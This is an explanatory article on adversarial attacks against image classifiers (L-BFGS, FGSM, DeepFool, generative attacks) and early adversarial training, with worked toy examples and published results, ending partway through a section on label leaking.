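# Adversarial attacks on neural networks: L-BFGS, FGSM, DeepFool and generative models, and their use against vehicle perception

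## What an adversarial example is and how an attack is set up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately made or altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person would not. The procedure that produces one is an adversarial attack. Most published cases concern images and neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable weights that are learned from labelled examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs so slightly that a viewer could hardly tell, and AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, labelled the results "ostrich".

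The attacker in this setting changes only the input to the trained network, not the network itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the weights. Evasion is older than deep networks, and NIST mentions work from 2004 on spam filters that were simple linear models. The new finding in 2013 was that networks with excellent accuracy on ordinary test images failed on almost identical inputs. As an example of the risk, Carlini and Wagner (2016) wrote in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that an attacker might use such inputs to make a self-driving car take unwanted actions.

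### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x, with one brightness value per pixel for a greyscale image and three for a colour image. These values are usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The classifier outputs the class with the largest number.

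Most of the early measurements come from three public image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet contains much larger photographs, and the version commonly used for attacks has 1,000 classes. ImageNet is so big that most attack papers test on only part of it, as Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples*.

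Real networks are too large to follow by hand, but a toy classifier with two inputs and one score already has most of the relevant parts:

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2.8$$

The classifier outputs class A when the score is positive and class B when it is negative. The inputs x₁ and x₂ could be the brightness values of a two-pixel image. For the input (0.6, 0.5), the score is 1.8 + 2.0 − 2.8 = 1.0, so the output is A. A neural network stacks many layers of such weighted sums, with a non-linear function after each. Even so, two of the best-known attacks treat the network as if it were linear, like this classifier, close to a given input.

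### The loss and its two gradients

Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong the network is on an example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write it as J(θ, x, y), where θ is the weights, x the input and y the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. If the network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9, the loss on that image is about 0.1, and if the probability is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

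A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of a set of numbers changes. During training, those numbers are the network's weights. The trainer holds the images fixed, computes how the loss responds to each weight, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the input gradient, which lists how the loss (or a class score) responds to each pixel. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, yields either gradient efficiently.

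In the toy classifier, the score rises by 3 for each unit of x₁ and by 4 for each unit of x₂, so its gradient with respect to the input is (3, 4), which is the same as the weights. Its gradient with respect to those two weights is the input, (0.6, 0.5). An attacker who wants the answer to be B can tell from the input gradient that both pixels should get darker, and that the same change to the second pixel affects the score more.

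An attack that follows the input gradient fails if the gradient carries no usable information. Some defences have made the gradient useless in this way, even though adversarial examples could still fool the network. This is called gradient masking. NIST describes how researchers broke several such defences by using an approximate gradient instead.

### Distance to the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's answer switches from one class to another. For the toy classifier, it is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2.8. For a network, it is generally a curved surface on which the two highest scores tie. This surface lies in a space with as many dimensions as the image has values.

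The perturbation, written r, is the difference between the altered input and the original. Two measures of its size recur throughout the literature:

$$\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{r_1^2 + \dots + r_n^2} \qquad\qquad \|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|$$

The size of a perturbation is hard to interpret without knowing which norm was used to measure it. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the perturbation, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. Switching one MNIST pixel from full black to full white gives 1.0 in both norms. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives 2.8 in L2 but only 0.1 in L∞.

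Neither norm tracks what people notice. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure captures human perception perfectly, and they use the standard ones largely because earlier work did. The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation a test allows in a given norm, so it is also an imperfect guide to what people notice. Common L∞ budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (eight steps of brightness out of 255) and 0.3 on MNIST. The MNIST budget is almost ten times as large, which is tolerable only because MNIST pixels are effectively either ink or blank paper. Goodfellow and colleagues, who used 0.25, remark that people can still read the digits easily.

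### What the attacker is after, and what the attacker knows

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one particular wrong class, such as a speed-limit sign in place of a stop sign, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. With two classes, as in the toy example, the two attacks are the same. With 1,000 classes they differ considerably, because some wrong classes are much closer to the original input than others. Carlini and Wagner therefore report targeted results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. They treat an untargeted attack as roughly equivalent to trying every target and keeping the result closest to the original input.

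Attacks differ in the attacker's access to the model as well as in their aim. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its weights, so it can compute input gradients directly. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or no information from the model at all. The outputs may include scores or only labels, and the search for an adversarial example is harder with labels alone. An attacker without the weights can also train a substitute network, attack it, and submit the results to the real target. This relies on transfer, where an adversarial example made for one model also misleads another.

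NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study white-box ones. In one case from its report, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. White-box results on image classifiers are best taken mainly as measurements of a model's weakness, and only secondarily as forecasts of what criminals will do.

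Most of this work also assumes that the attacker can set pixel values directly. In a physical attack, the attacker cannot do this and instead changes an object, such as a road sign, that the camera then records.

### Two different problems

Attackers solve one of two optimisation problems. The first is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the answer:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x+r) \neq \text{label}(x), \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

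The last condition keeps every pixel within the range of a valid image. For a targeted attack, the requirement becomes that the label of x + r equals the chosen class. The second problem is to do the most damage within a budget:

$$\text{maximise } J(\theta, x+r, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\| \leq \varepsilon, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

The first problem has an exact solution for the toy classifier. In L2, the score falls fastest in the direction opposite the gradient (3, 4), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so each unit of distance lowers the score by 5. The score starts at 1.0, so the boundary is 1/5 = 0.2 away. The perturbation is (−0.12, −0.16), which leads to the point (0.48, 0.34), where the score is zero. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) states the general rule that, for a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is the absolute score divided by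 the L2 norm of the weights.

L∞ counts only the largest change, so moving both values by the full amount t makes the perturbation no larger than moving just one. The score then falls by 3t + 4t = 7t and reaches zero at t = 1/7, or about 0.143. The divisor is now the sum of the absolute weights. The perturbation (−0.143, −0.143) points in a slightly different direction from the L2 solution. It is larger than the L2 solution when measured in L2 (0.202 against 0.2), but smaller when measured in L∞ (0.143 against 0.16). An actual attack has to go slightly further in either case, since both points lie on the boundary.

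In the second problem, with an L∞ budget of ε = 0.1, an attacker can lower the score only to 0.3, so the attack fails. With ε = 0.15, the attacker can lower it to −0.05, and the attack succeeds.

A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on a given input, so researchers report its success rate at a given ε. For defenses, they report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. This is the usual measure for adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. A minimum-perturbation attack has no limit on the size of the perturbation r and usually succeeds on nearly every input, so the size of r it needed is more informative than its success rate.

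The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues and DeepFool address the first problem. L-BFGS is named after the general-purpose optimisation routine it uses, and DeepFool steps repeatedly towards the nearest boundary. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues addresses the second problem by taking a single step of preset size. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) divide the 102 attack implementations in their benchmark, *AttackBench*, in the same way, and warn that success rates and median perturbation sizes do not allow a direct comparison between the two groups. For example, if DeepFool misled a network on 100% of images and FGSM on 80%, that alone would not show which attack was stronger.

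A fixed-budget attack can be compared with a minimum-perturbation attack by finding the ε it needs to succeed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raised FGSM's ε until it misled the network on 90% of the data, then compared perturbation sizes. Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest successful ε on each input separately, by doubling or halving it and then narrowing the range. Converting minimum-perturbation results to fixed-budget results is easier. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) prefer minimum-perturbation attacks because one run gives the accuracy at every budget ε, by counting the inputs whose smallest r exceeds ε. In the toy example, the smallest r is 1/7, so the attack fails at ε = 0.1 and succeeds at ε = 0.15.

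For a real network, though, these attacks are not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. The search can settle on a perturbation that no small adjustment improves, even though a much smaller one exists elsewhere. A perturbation that works proves that the boundary is at most that far away, so Carlini and Wagner describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness. A failed attack does not prove that the network is safe. Establishing a lower bound takes a mathematical proof, which is considerably harder to obtain.

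Unrestricted adversarial examples fit neither formula because they need not lie close to any original input, so there may be no r to measure. For these, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, replace the norm limit with the looser condition that people would still accept the image as belonging to the correct class. This condition is closer to what matters but far harder to check automatically.

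### The four attack families

Generative models can produce both unrestricted examples and ordinary small perturbations. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents AdvGAN, which produces small perturbations. It builds on the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network learns to produce samples that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real data. Once the generator is trained, each new perturbation takes a single pass through it. AdvGAN represents generative attacks in the table below, although others have different aims.

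The running times come from two papers and can be compared only within the same paper. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed the first three attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using a 2015 laptop. Xiao and colleagues timed AdvGAN, excluding the time needed to train the generator. They also timed FGSM at 0.06 seconds per 1,000 images, more than a hundred times faster than the laptop figures, probably because they used better hardware and processed many images at once.

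| Attack | Year | What it minimises or maximises | Access needed | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 2013 | Minimises a weighted sum of perturbation size and the loss for a chosen wrong class | White-box | From over 2 s to over 50 s |
| FGSM | 2014 | Maximises a linear approximation of the loss within an L∞ budget | White-box | 10–180 ms (one gradient) |
| DeepFool | 2015 | Minimises the distance to the nearest boundary, usually in L2, by repeated linear approximation | White-box | 50–1,100 ms (typically under three steps) |
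| Generative models (AdvGAN) | 2018 | Trains a generator to minimise the loss for a chosen wrong class, plus penalties for unrealistic images and large perturbations | White-box while training the generator, none afterwards; a black-box version uses queries | Under 0.01 ms, after training |

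## The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues set out to solve the targeted form of the minimum-perturbation problem. For an image x with m values and a target class l, it is

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Computing the exact answer is hard, mainly because of the condition on the label. A gradient-based optimiser needs a signal that shows whether a small change to the pixels brings it closer to its goal. The label provides no such signal, since it stays the same up to the decision boundary and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner start from the same problem and also avoid solving it directly, because the label condition is so non-linear.

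Szegedy and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty:

$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The loss is computed for the target class l, so it falls as the network gives l more probability. Minimising it moves the image towards l, while the term c|r| pulls it back towards the original, and the positive constant c sets the balance. This version doesn't guarantee that the label changes, so the attacker runs an inner search for r at one value of c, checks the label, and repeats with other values of c in an outer search.

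Fixing the target class makes the problem easier. For a linear classifier, the inputs with label l form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it, so finding the nearest input with that label is a convex problem. An untargeted attacker instead needs the nearest point outside the original class's region. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) points out that this problem is non-convex even for a linear model. Trying every target in turn would avoid this, but Tabacof and Valle considered it too computationally demanding with ImageNet's hundreds of classes and picked targets at random.

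### The inner search

L-BFGS stands for limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno, named after the four mathematicians behind the original method. Szegedy and colleagues also used L-BFGS to train their MNIST models.

Plain gradient descent follows the slope downhill, but the slope alone does not show how far to go. Newton's method also uses the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes, to compute where the slope should reach zero. For an image with n values, the curvature is a table of n × n numbers. One network that Tabacof and Valle attacked takes 146,523 input values, so its table would have about 21 billion entries. L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method, instead estimates the curvature from how the gradient changed over the last few steps. With 15 stored steps, as in their experiments, it stores only about 4.4 million numbers.

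The toy classifier shows the idea in one dimension. The input (0.6, 0.5) again has a score f of 1.0, and the target is B, for which the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(f)). The best direction is again opposite the gradient, so only the length t of the perturbation is unknown, and a move of length t brings the score to 1 − 5t. With c = 2, the attacker minimises

$$2t + \log(1 + e^{\,1-5t})$$

The slope of this function is −1.66 at t = 0 and −1.11 at t = 0.1. It has risen by 0.54 over a distance of 0.1, or 5.4 per unit, so at that rate it should reach zero after another 1.11/5.4 = 0.205, at t = 0.305. Repeating the estimate with the two latest points gives t = 0.282, close to the true minimum at 0.281.

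With many pixels, the same estimate needs some linear algebra. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the algorithm in full, and each round comes down to three steps:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current image and the direction d = −Hg, where H is the current estimate of the inverse of the curvature table.
2. Move along d, trying the full step first. Accept a step length only if it lowers the objective by enough, given the initial slope, and if the slope along d has flattened sufficiently.
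3. Store the step and the resulting change in the gradient, drop the oldest stored pair if the memory is full, and update H from the stored pairs.

Basic L-BFGS cannot enforce limits on pixel values. In each round, the box-constrained version, L-BFGS-B, finds which pixels should stay at a limit, holds those fixed and optimises the rest. This matters a great deal on MNIST, where most pixels are fully black or fully white and can move in only one direction. Without the limits, the optimiser could push a black background pixel outside the valid range.

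### The outer search, and a slip in its description

Setting the slope to zero in the toy example shows that the inner search stops where the probability of class A has fallen to c/5. That probability starts at 0.73, so for any c above about 3.66 the best perturbation is zero.

| c | Probability of A at the solution | Length of r | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0 | A |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.119 | A |
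| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.200 | On the boundary |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.281 | B |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.477 | B |

The attack fails at c = 3 because the penalty on distance is too heavy. At c = 1 it succeeds, but the perturbation is more than twice as long as necessary. The threshold is c = 2.5, where the length of r equals the true distance to the boundary, 0.2. An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation therefore looks for the largest c at which the attack still succeeds, here just below 2.5.

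Szegedy and colleagues describe the opposite search, a line search for the minimum c > 0 at which the solution has the target label. Taken literally, this search has no answer in the toy example, because every positive c below 2.5 also succeeds and there is no smallest one. As c approaches zero, the distance term has almost no weight, and the solution moves to the all-black image (0, 0), at a distance of 0.78. The tiny perturbations in their results suggest that their code searched in the right direction and that only the sentence describing it is wrong. The sentence would be correct if c multiplied the loss instead of the norm.

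Carlini and Wagner avoid the slip when they restate the attack. They keep c on the distance term but describe the outer search as finding the c that yields an adversarial example at minimum distance. They also square the norm, as does *Foolbox* (2017), a software library of attacks. Squaring moves the threshold in the toy example from 2.5 to 6.25, but the perturbation at the threshold is still 0.2 long. For their own attacks, Carlini and Wagner move c to the other term and minimise the distance plus c times an attack loss, so the search should look for the smallest c that succeeds.

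Other descriptions are less careful. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) repeats the original wording. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, multiplies the norm by c and then recommends raising c until the attack succeeds. In the toy example, following this advice from c = 3 would produce ever shorter perturbations that never reach class B.

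Tabacof and Valle give a procedure that works, using a constant C that weights the loss. C corresponds to 1/c, so the toy threshold becomes C = 0.4. They start from a very small C and double it until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halve the interval between a C at which it fails and one at which it succeeds. If the search starts at C = 0.125 in the toy example, the attack fails there and at 0.25, then succeeds at 0.5 with a perturbation of length 0.281. Halving the interval then gives successful perturbations of length 0.234 and 0.206, and further halving brings the length closer to 0.2. Each inner search starts from the r found by the previous one, which saves time.

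### Why the result is only approximate for a network

For any given c, the best solution is the shortest perturbation that reaches its level of loss, because a shorter one with the same loss would make the total smaller. In the toy example, class B wins exactly when its loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), so the attacker needs the shortest perturbation that reaches this level. Because the loss is convex (it curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl), lowering c moves the solution smoothly through every level, including this one. Szegedy and colleagues state that their method would be exact for convex losses and is an approximation for neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex.

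Without convexity, the outer search can skip the best answer altogether. Suppose that the attacker has only three options:

- no perturbation, with a loss of 2.1
- a perturbation of length 0.2, with a loss of 0.6
- a perturbation of length 0.25, with a loss of 0.1

The perturbation of length 0.2 succeeds, since 0.6 is below 0.69. With c = 9, the totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 2.35, so the attacker keeps the original image and fails. With c = 7, they are 2.1, 2.0 and 1.85, so the attacker takes the longest perturbation. No value of c selects the perturbation of length 0.2, so even a perfect optimiser would return the one of length 0.25.

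L-BFGS can also settle in a local minimum that is not the lowest one, so for a given c it may miss a successful perturbation.

Even with a convex loss, the claim of exactness holds only for two-class problems. With more classes, the loss for l depends on the scores of all the rival classes, while the boundary depends only on the highest-scoring rival. The perturbation that lowers the loss most for its size is therefore not always the smallest one that crosses the boundary.

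Carlini and Wagner measured two of these effects, though with a different optimiser, Adam. Using their best attack loss, they compared the result at the smallest successful c with the best result over all values of c. The two were within 5% in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%, so the smallest successful c is a good choice but not always the best one. On MNIST, cross-entropy and their best loss both always succeeded against random targets, but cross-entropy needed perturbations about 20 to 27% longer. They attribute this to keeping c fixed, because the distance and the loss change at different rates as the search moves away from the original image, so no single c suits the whole path. They built their successor to the L-BFGS attack around the better loss.

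### What the attack found

Szegedy and colleagues report that they found a very close adversarial example for every sample on every network they studied. They measure its size as the root-mean-square change per pixel value:

$$\text{distortion} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}{n}} = \frac{\|r\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In "Intriguing properties of neural networks", the altered photographs that AlexNet labeled "ostrich" had an average distortion of 0.006508 over 64 examples. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the paper's MNIST tests, this is about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The examples printed in the paper were chosen at random.

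Image files store only whole brightness steps, so rounding can undo such small changes. Carlini and Wagner point out that earlier work largely ignored this problem. They round each pixel to the nearest step and, if that spoils the attack, repair it by changing one pixel at a time.

The attack also worked on a car detector built on QuocNet, a network with about a billion weights trained on some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. After small changes to the images, the detector no longer recognised cars that it had identified correctly. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists the L-BFGS attack as untargeted and tested only on MNIST. Both entries are mistaken, because the formula includes a target l and the ostrich images are not from MNIST.

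On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues measured the average distortion needed to reduce a model's accuracy on its training images to 0%. They compared linear classifiers, small networks and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. They trained the linear classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The last column gives the distortion as an L2 norm, found by multiplying it by √784 = 28.

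| Model | Test error | Average minimum distortion | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units, plus a linear classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

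The model that was hardest to fool was also by far the least accurate. Extreme weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed to fool it, but it misclassified one digit in five even without an attack. Among the accurate models, fooling the autoencoder required the largest changes, but the attack still reduced its accuracy to 0%.

The MNIST distortions are around ten times the AlexNet figure, and the altered digits are visibly smudged. But AlexNet takes roughly 150,000 input values, so its distortion of 0.0065 amounts to an L2 norm of about 2.5, which is more than the small MNIST networks required. The photographs look untouched because the change is spread over so many more values.

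Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise to the digits to check whether any change of this size would cause errors. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused none in either of the two small networks, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the whole range from black to white and made the digits hardly readable, left accuracy at 51%. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters far more than its size, and random testing is unlikely to find these failures.

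The adversarial examples also fooled some other models, which was one reason Szegedy and colleagues thought training on such examples might improve networks in general.

### The first adversarial training

They tried the idea on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. During training they kept a pool of adversarial examples, mixed it into the original data, and continually replaced a random part of it with new examples. This kept the pool roughly up to date as the weights changed. The network reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully tuned dropout, which switches off random units during training.

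Szegedy and colleagues saw this improvement only when they also attacked the network's hidden layers. They treated a layer's output as if it were the input image, searched for a small change to it that produced a wrong answer, and trained the layers above on the result. They kept a separate pool of adversarial examples for each layer and alternated between the pools. Examples for the higher layers seemed considerably more useful than those for the input or the lower layers.

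This experiment provides little evidence about defence. A change to a hidden layer need not correspond to any change in an image, and the reported figures are errors on ordinary test digits, not accuracy under attack. The gain over dropout is also small, about ten of the 10,000 test images, and the researchers call the experiment preliminary.

Later results on perturbing hidden layers were mixed. Goodfellow and colleagues, using FGSM, which needs much less computation, found it usually better to perturb only the input when a network's hidden units have no upper limit. Such a network can make its hidden values so large that a perturbation of fixed size has little effect. The 2013 network's sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1, may explain part of the difference.

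Goodfellow and colleagues also note that nobody had shown L-BFGS adversarial training to beat dropout on a leading benchmark. They attribute this partly to the computation required, since every adversarial example needs its own constrained optimisation inside the training loop. Tabacof and Valle allow up to 150 iterations for each value of their constant, and each iteration needs at least one gradient. With ten values, one image can take 1,500 gradients, whereas ordinary training needs one per image in each pass through the data. At two seconds per image, roughly the fastest time Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured, attacking the 60,000 MNIST training images once would take about 33 hours. At the same speed, the 1.2 million ImageNet training images would take four weeks, before allowing for the much larger networks that ImageNet requires.

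## The fast gradient sign method

The L-BFGS attack uses most of its computation to search for the smallest perturbation that works. Goodfellow and colleagues dropped that goal in FGSM, which fixes a maximum L∞ size and uses a single gradient to choose a perturbation within that limit. The perturbation is often larger than necessary, but computing it takes about as much work as one ordinary training step, so a trainer can generate fresh adversarial examples throughout training.

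### From a linear score to a network

Suppose that a model's score is w·x, meaning that the model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation r changes this score by w·r. Under an L∞ budget, each rᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so an attacker who wants to raise the score can choose them one at a time. The best choice is +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. Each pixel then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score:

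$$r = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w) \qquad\qquad w \cdot r = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

Here n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues leave ε out of the first formula, evidently by mistake, since they include it in the second. To lower the score, an attacker reverses every sign.

A network has no single set of weights that links its pixels to its output. Close to the original image, however, a linear approximation describes how the loss changes:

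$$J(\theta, x+r, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + r \cdot \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on r. In the second, the input gradient has taken the place of w, so the same argument gives the perturbation that raises the approximate loss the most:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

For logistic regression, a two-class linear classifier with a cross-entropy loss, the FGSM perturbation is the most damaging one within the budget, because the loss always rises as the score of the correct class falls. For a network, the perturbation is only as good as the linear approximation of the loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM is guaranteed to find the best perturbation if the input gradient is the same at every point within the budget. This condition matters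 a great deal when networks train on FGSM examples.

The attack has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label (the forward pass).
2. Use backpropagation to compute how that loss responds to each pixel value (the backward pass).
3. Replace each entry of this gradient with its sign.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image.
5. Clip any value that has left the valid range from 0 to 1.

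The third step discards the size of each gradient entry, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly. This extra change does not increase the perturbation's L∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any pixel.

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong class and moves in the direction that lowers it:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y_{\text{target}}))$$

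In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) target either a random class or the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

In the toy classifier, the input (0.6, 0.5) has the label A and a score f of 1.0. The loss for A is log(1 + exp(−f)), or 0.313, and its input gradient is (−0.81, −1.08). Both signs are negative, so FGSM darkens both pixels by ε. With ε = 0.1, the new input is (0.5, 0.4). The loss rises to 0.554, but the score is still positive at 0.3, so the label stays A and the attack fails. With ε = 0.15, the input is (0.45, 0.35), the score is −0.05 and the label changes to B. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.502 at ε = 0.1, which slightly underestimates the increase, but FGSM uses the approximation only to choose the direction in which to change each pixel, and that direction is correct here.

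### Why many small changes add up

The change to the score grows with the number of inputs, n, but the L∞ norm of the perturbation does not. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If the average weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and the attacker moves every value by 1/255, a single brightness step, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a two-class linear model, that is enough to reduce the probability of the correct class from 95% to 5%.

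If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015, and it is as likely to help the model as to harm it. The right signs therefore produce a shift √n, or 388, times as large as random ones typically do. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the ratio is 28.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than the precision of its input. A linear model cannot ignore them, because it multiplies each change by a weight and adds up the results. This argument relies on weights not shrinking as images get larger, and researchers still dispute whether linearity is the real cause of adversarial examples.

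### What a single step achieves

On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25 to make a linear softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of the digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network reached an error rate of 87.15% and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. In the best-known result, FGSM with ε = 0.007 made GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, change its label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon".

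The ε for the digits is about 36 times the ε for the panda, partly because pixel values carry different information in the two kinds of image. A classifier could round each MNIST pixel to ink or blank paper and recover the digit after any change smaller than 0.5. In a photograph, the intermediate shades carry the content, and changing every pixel by a quarter of the range would be plainly visible. The panda's ε of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image on GoogLeNet's input scale.

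Such a small budget is enough because small changes to many input values add up. With an average weight magnitude of 0.01, moving 784 values by 0.25 shifts a linear score by about 2.0, while moving 150,528 values by 0.007 shifts it by about 10.5. The CIFAR-10 budget can't be compared directly with the usual 8/255 because it applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

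FGSM is much less reliable on ImageNet than on the digits. Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of 63 to 69% for budgets between 2/255 and 32/255, so a sixteenfold increase in the budget changed the error rate by only about six percentage points. Taking many small steps towards the least likely class raised the error rate above 99%. A single long step evidently wastes much of its budget, as one would expect if the gradient changes along the way.

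### Training on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues built FGSM into the training objective:

$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y)$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* sets α to 0.5, which gives the clean image and its adversarial version equal weight in the training loss, and tests no other values. The perturbation is recomputed at each training step, so the examples always target the current weights. This takes only one extra gradient per image.

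For logistic regression with labels y = ±1 and a constant term b, the loss on the worst-case input has a simple form:

$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left(\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| - y(w \cdot x + b)\right)\right)$$

The formula in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also multiplies the first term by y, which is correct only for y = 1. In the toy example with ε = 0.1, the first term is 0.7 and the loss is again 0.554.

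The adversarial penalty resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of absolute weights to the training loss. However, the adversarial penalty is applied inside the loss function and fades once the model classifies an example by a wide margin, whereas weight decay continues regardless of the margin. On maxout networks, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but even a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the network with an error rate above 5% on its training images.

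Adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on ordinary MNIST test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs. This was the best result then reported for networks that ignore the layout of the pixels, though the difference from an earlier result of 0.79% was not statistically significant.

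The effect on adversarial examples was far larger. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. To test whether random perturbations of the same size would work as well, the researchers trained two control networks on noisy images. The network trained with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and the one trained with noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε misclassified 90.4%. Kurakin and colleagues also found that training on noise gave no protection on ImageNet. Such training fails because random noise almost never produces the inputs that the network gets wrong.

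However, the 17.9% figure comes from the same attack that produced the training examples. The results already showed a slight sign of trouble, because FGSM examples made for the original network fooled the newly trained one more often (19.6%) than examples made for the trained network itself.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues used adversarial training on Inception v3, a much larger network, with ImageNet images. Half the images in each training batch were adversarial. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly, with ε in brightness steps out of 255.

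| Training | Test attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the true label | The same | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| One step towards the least likely class | The same | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |
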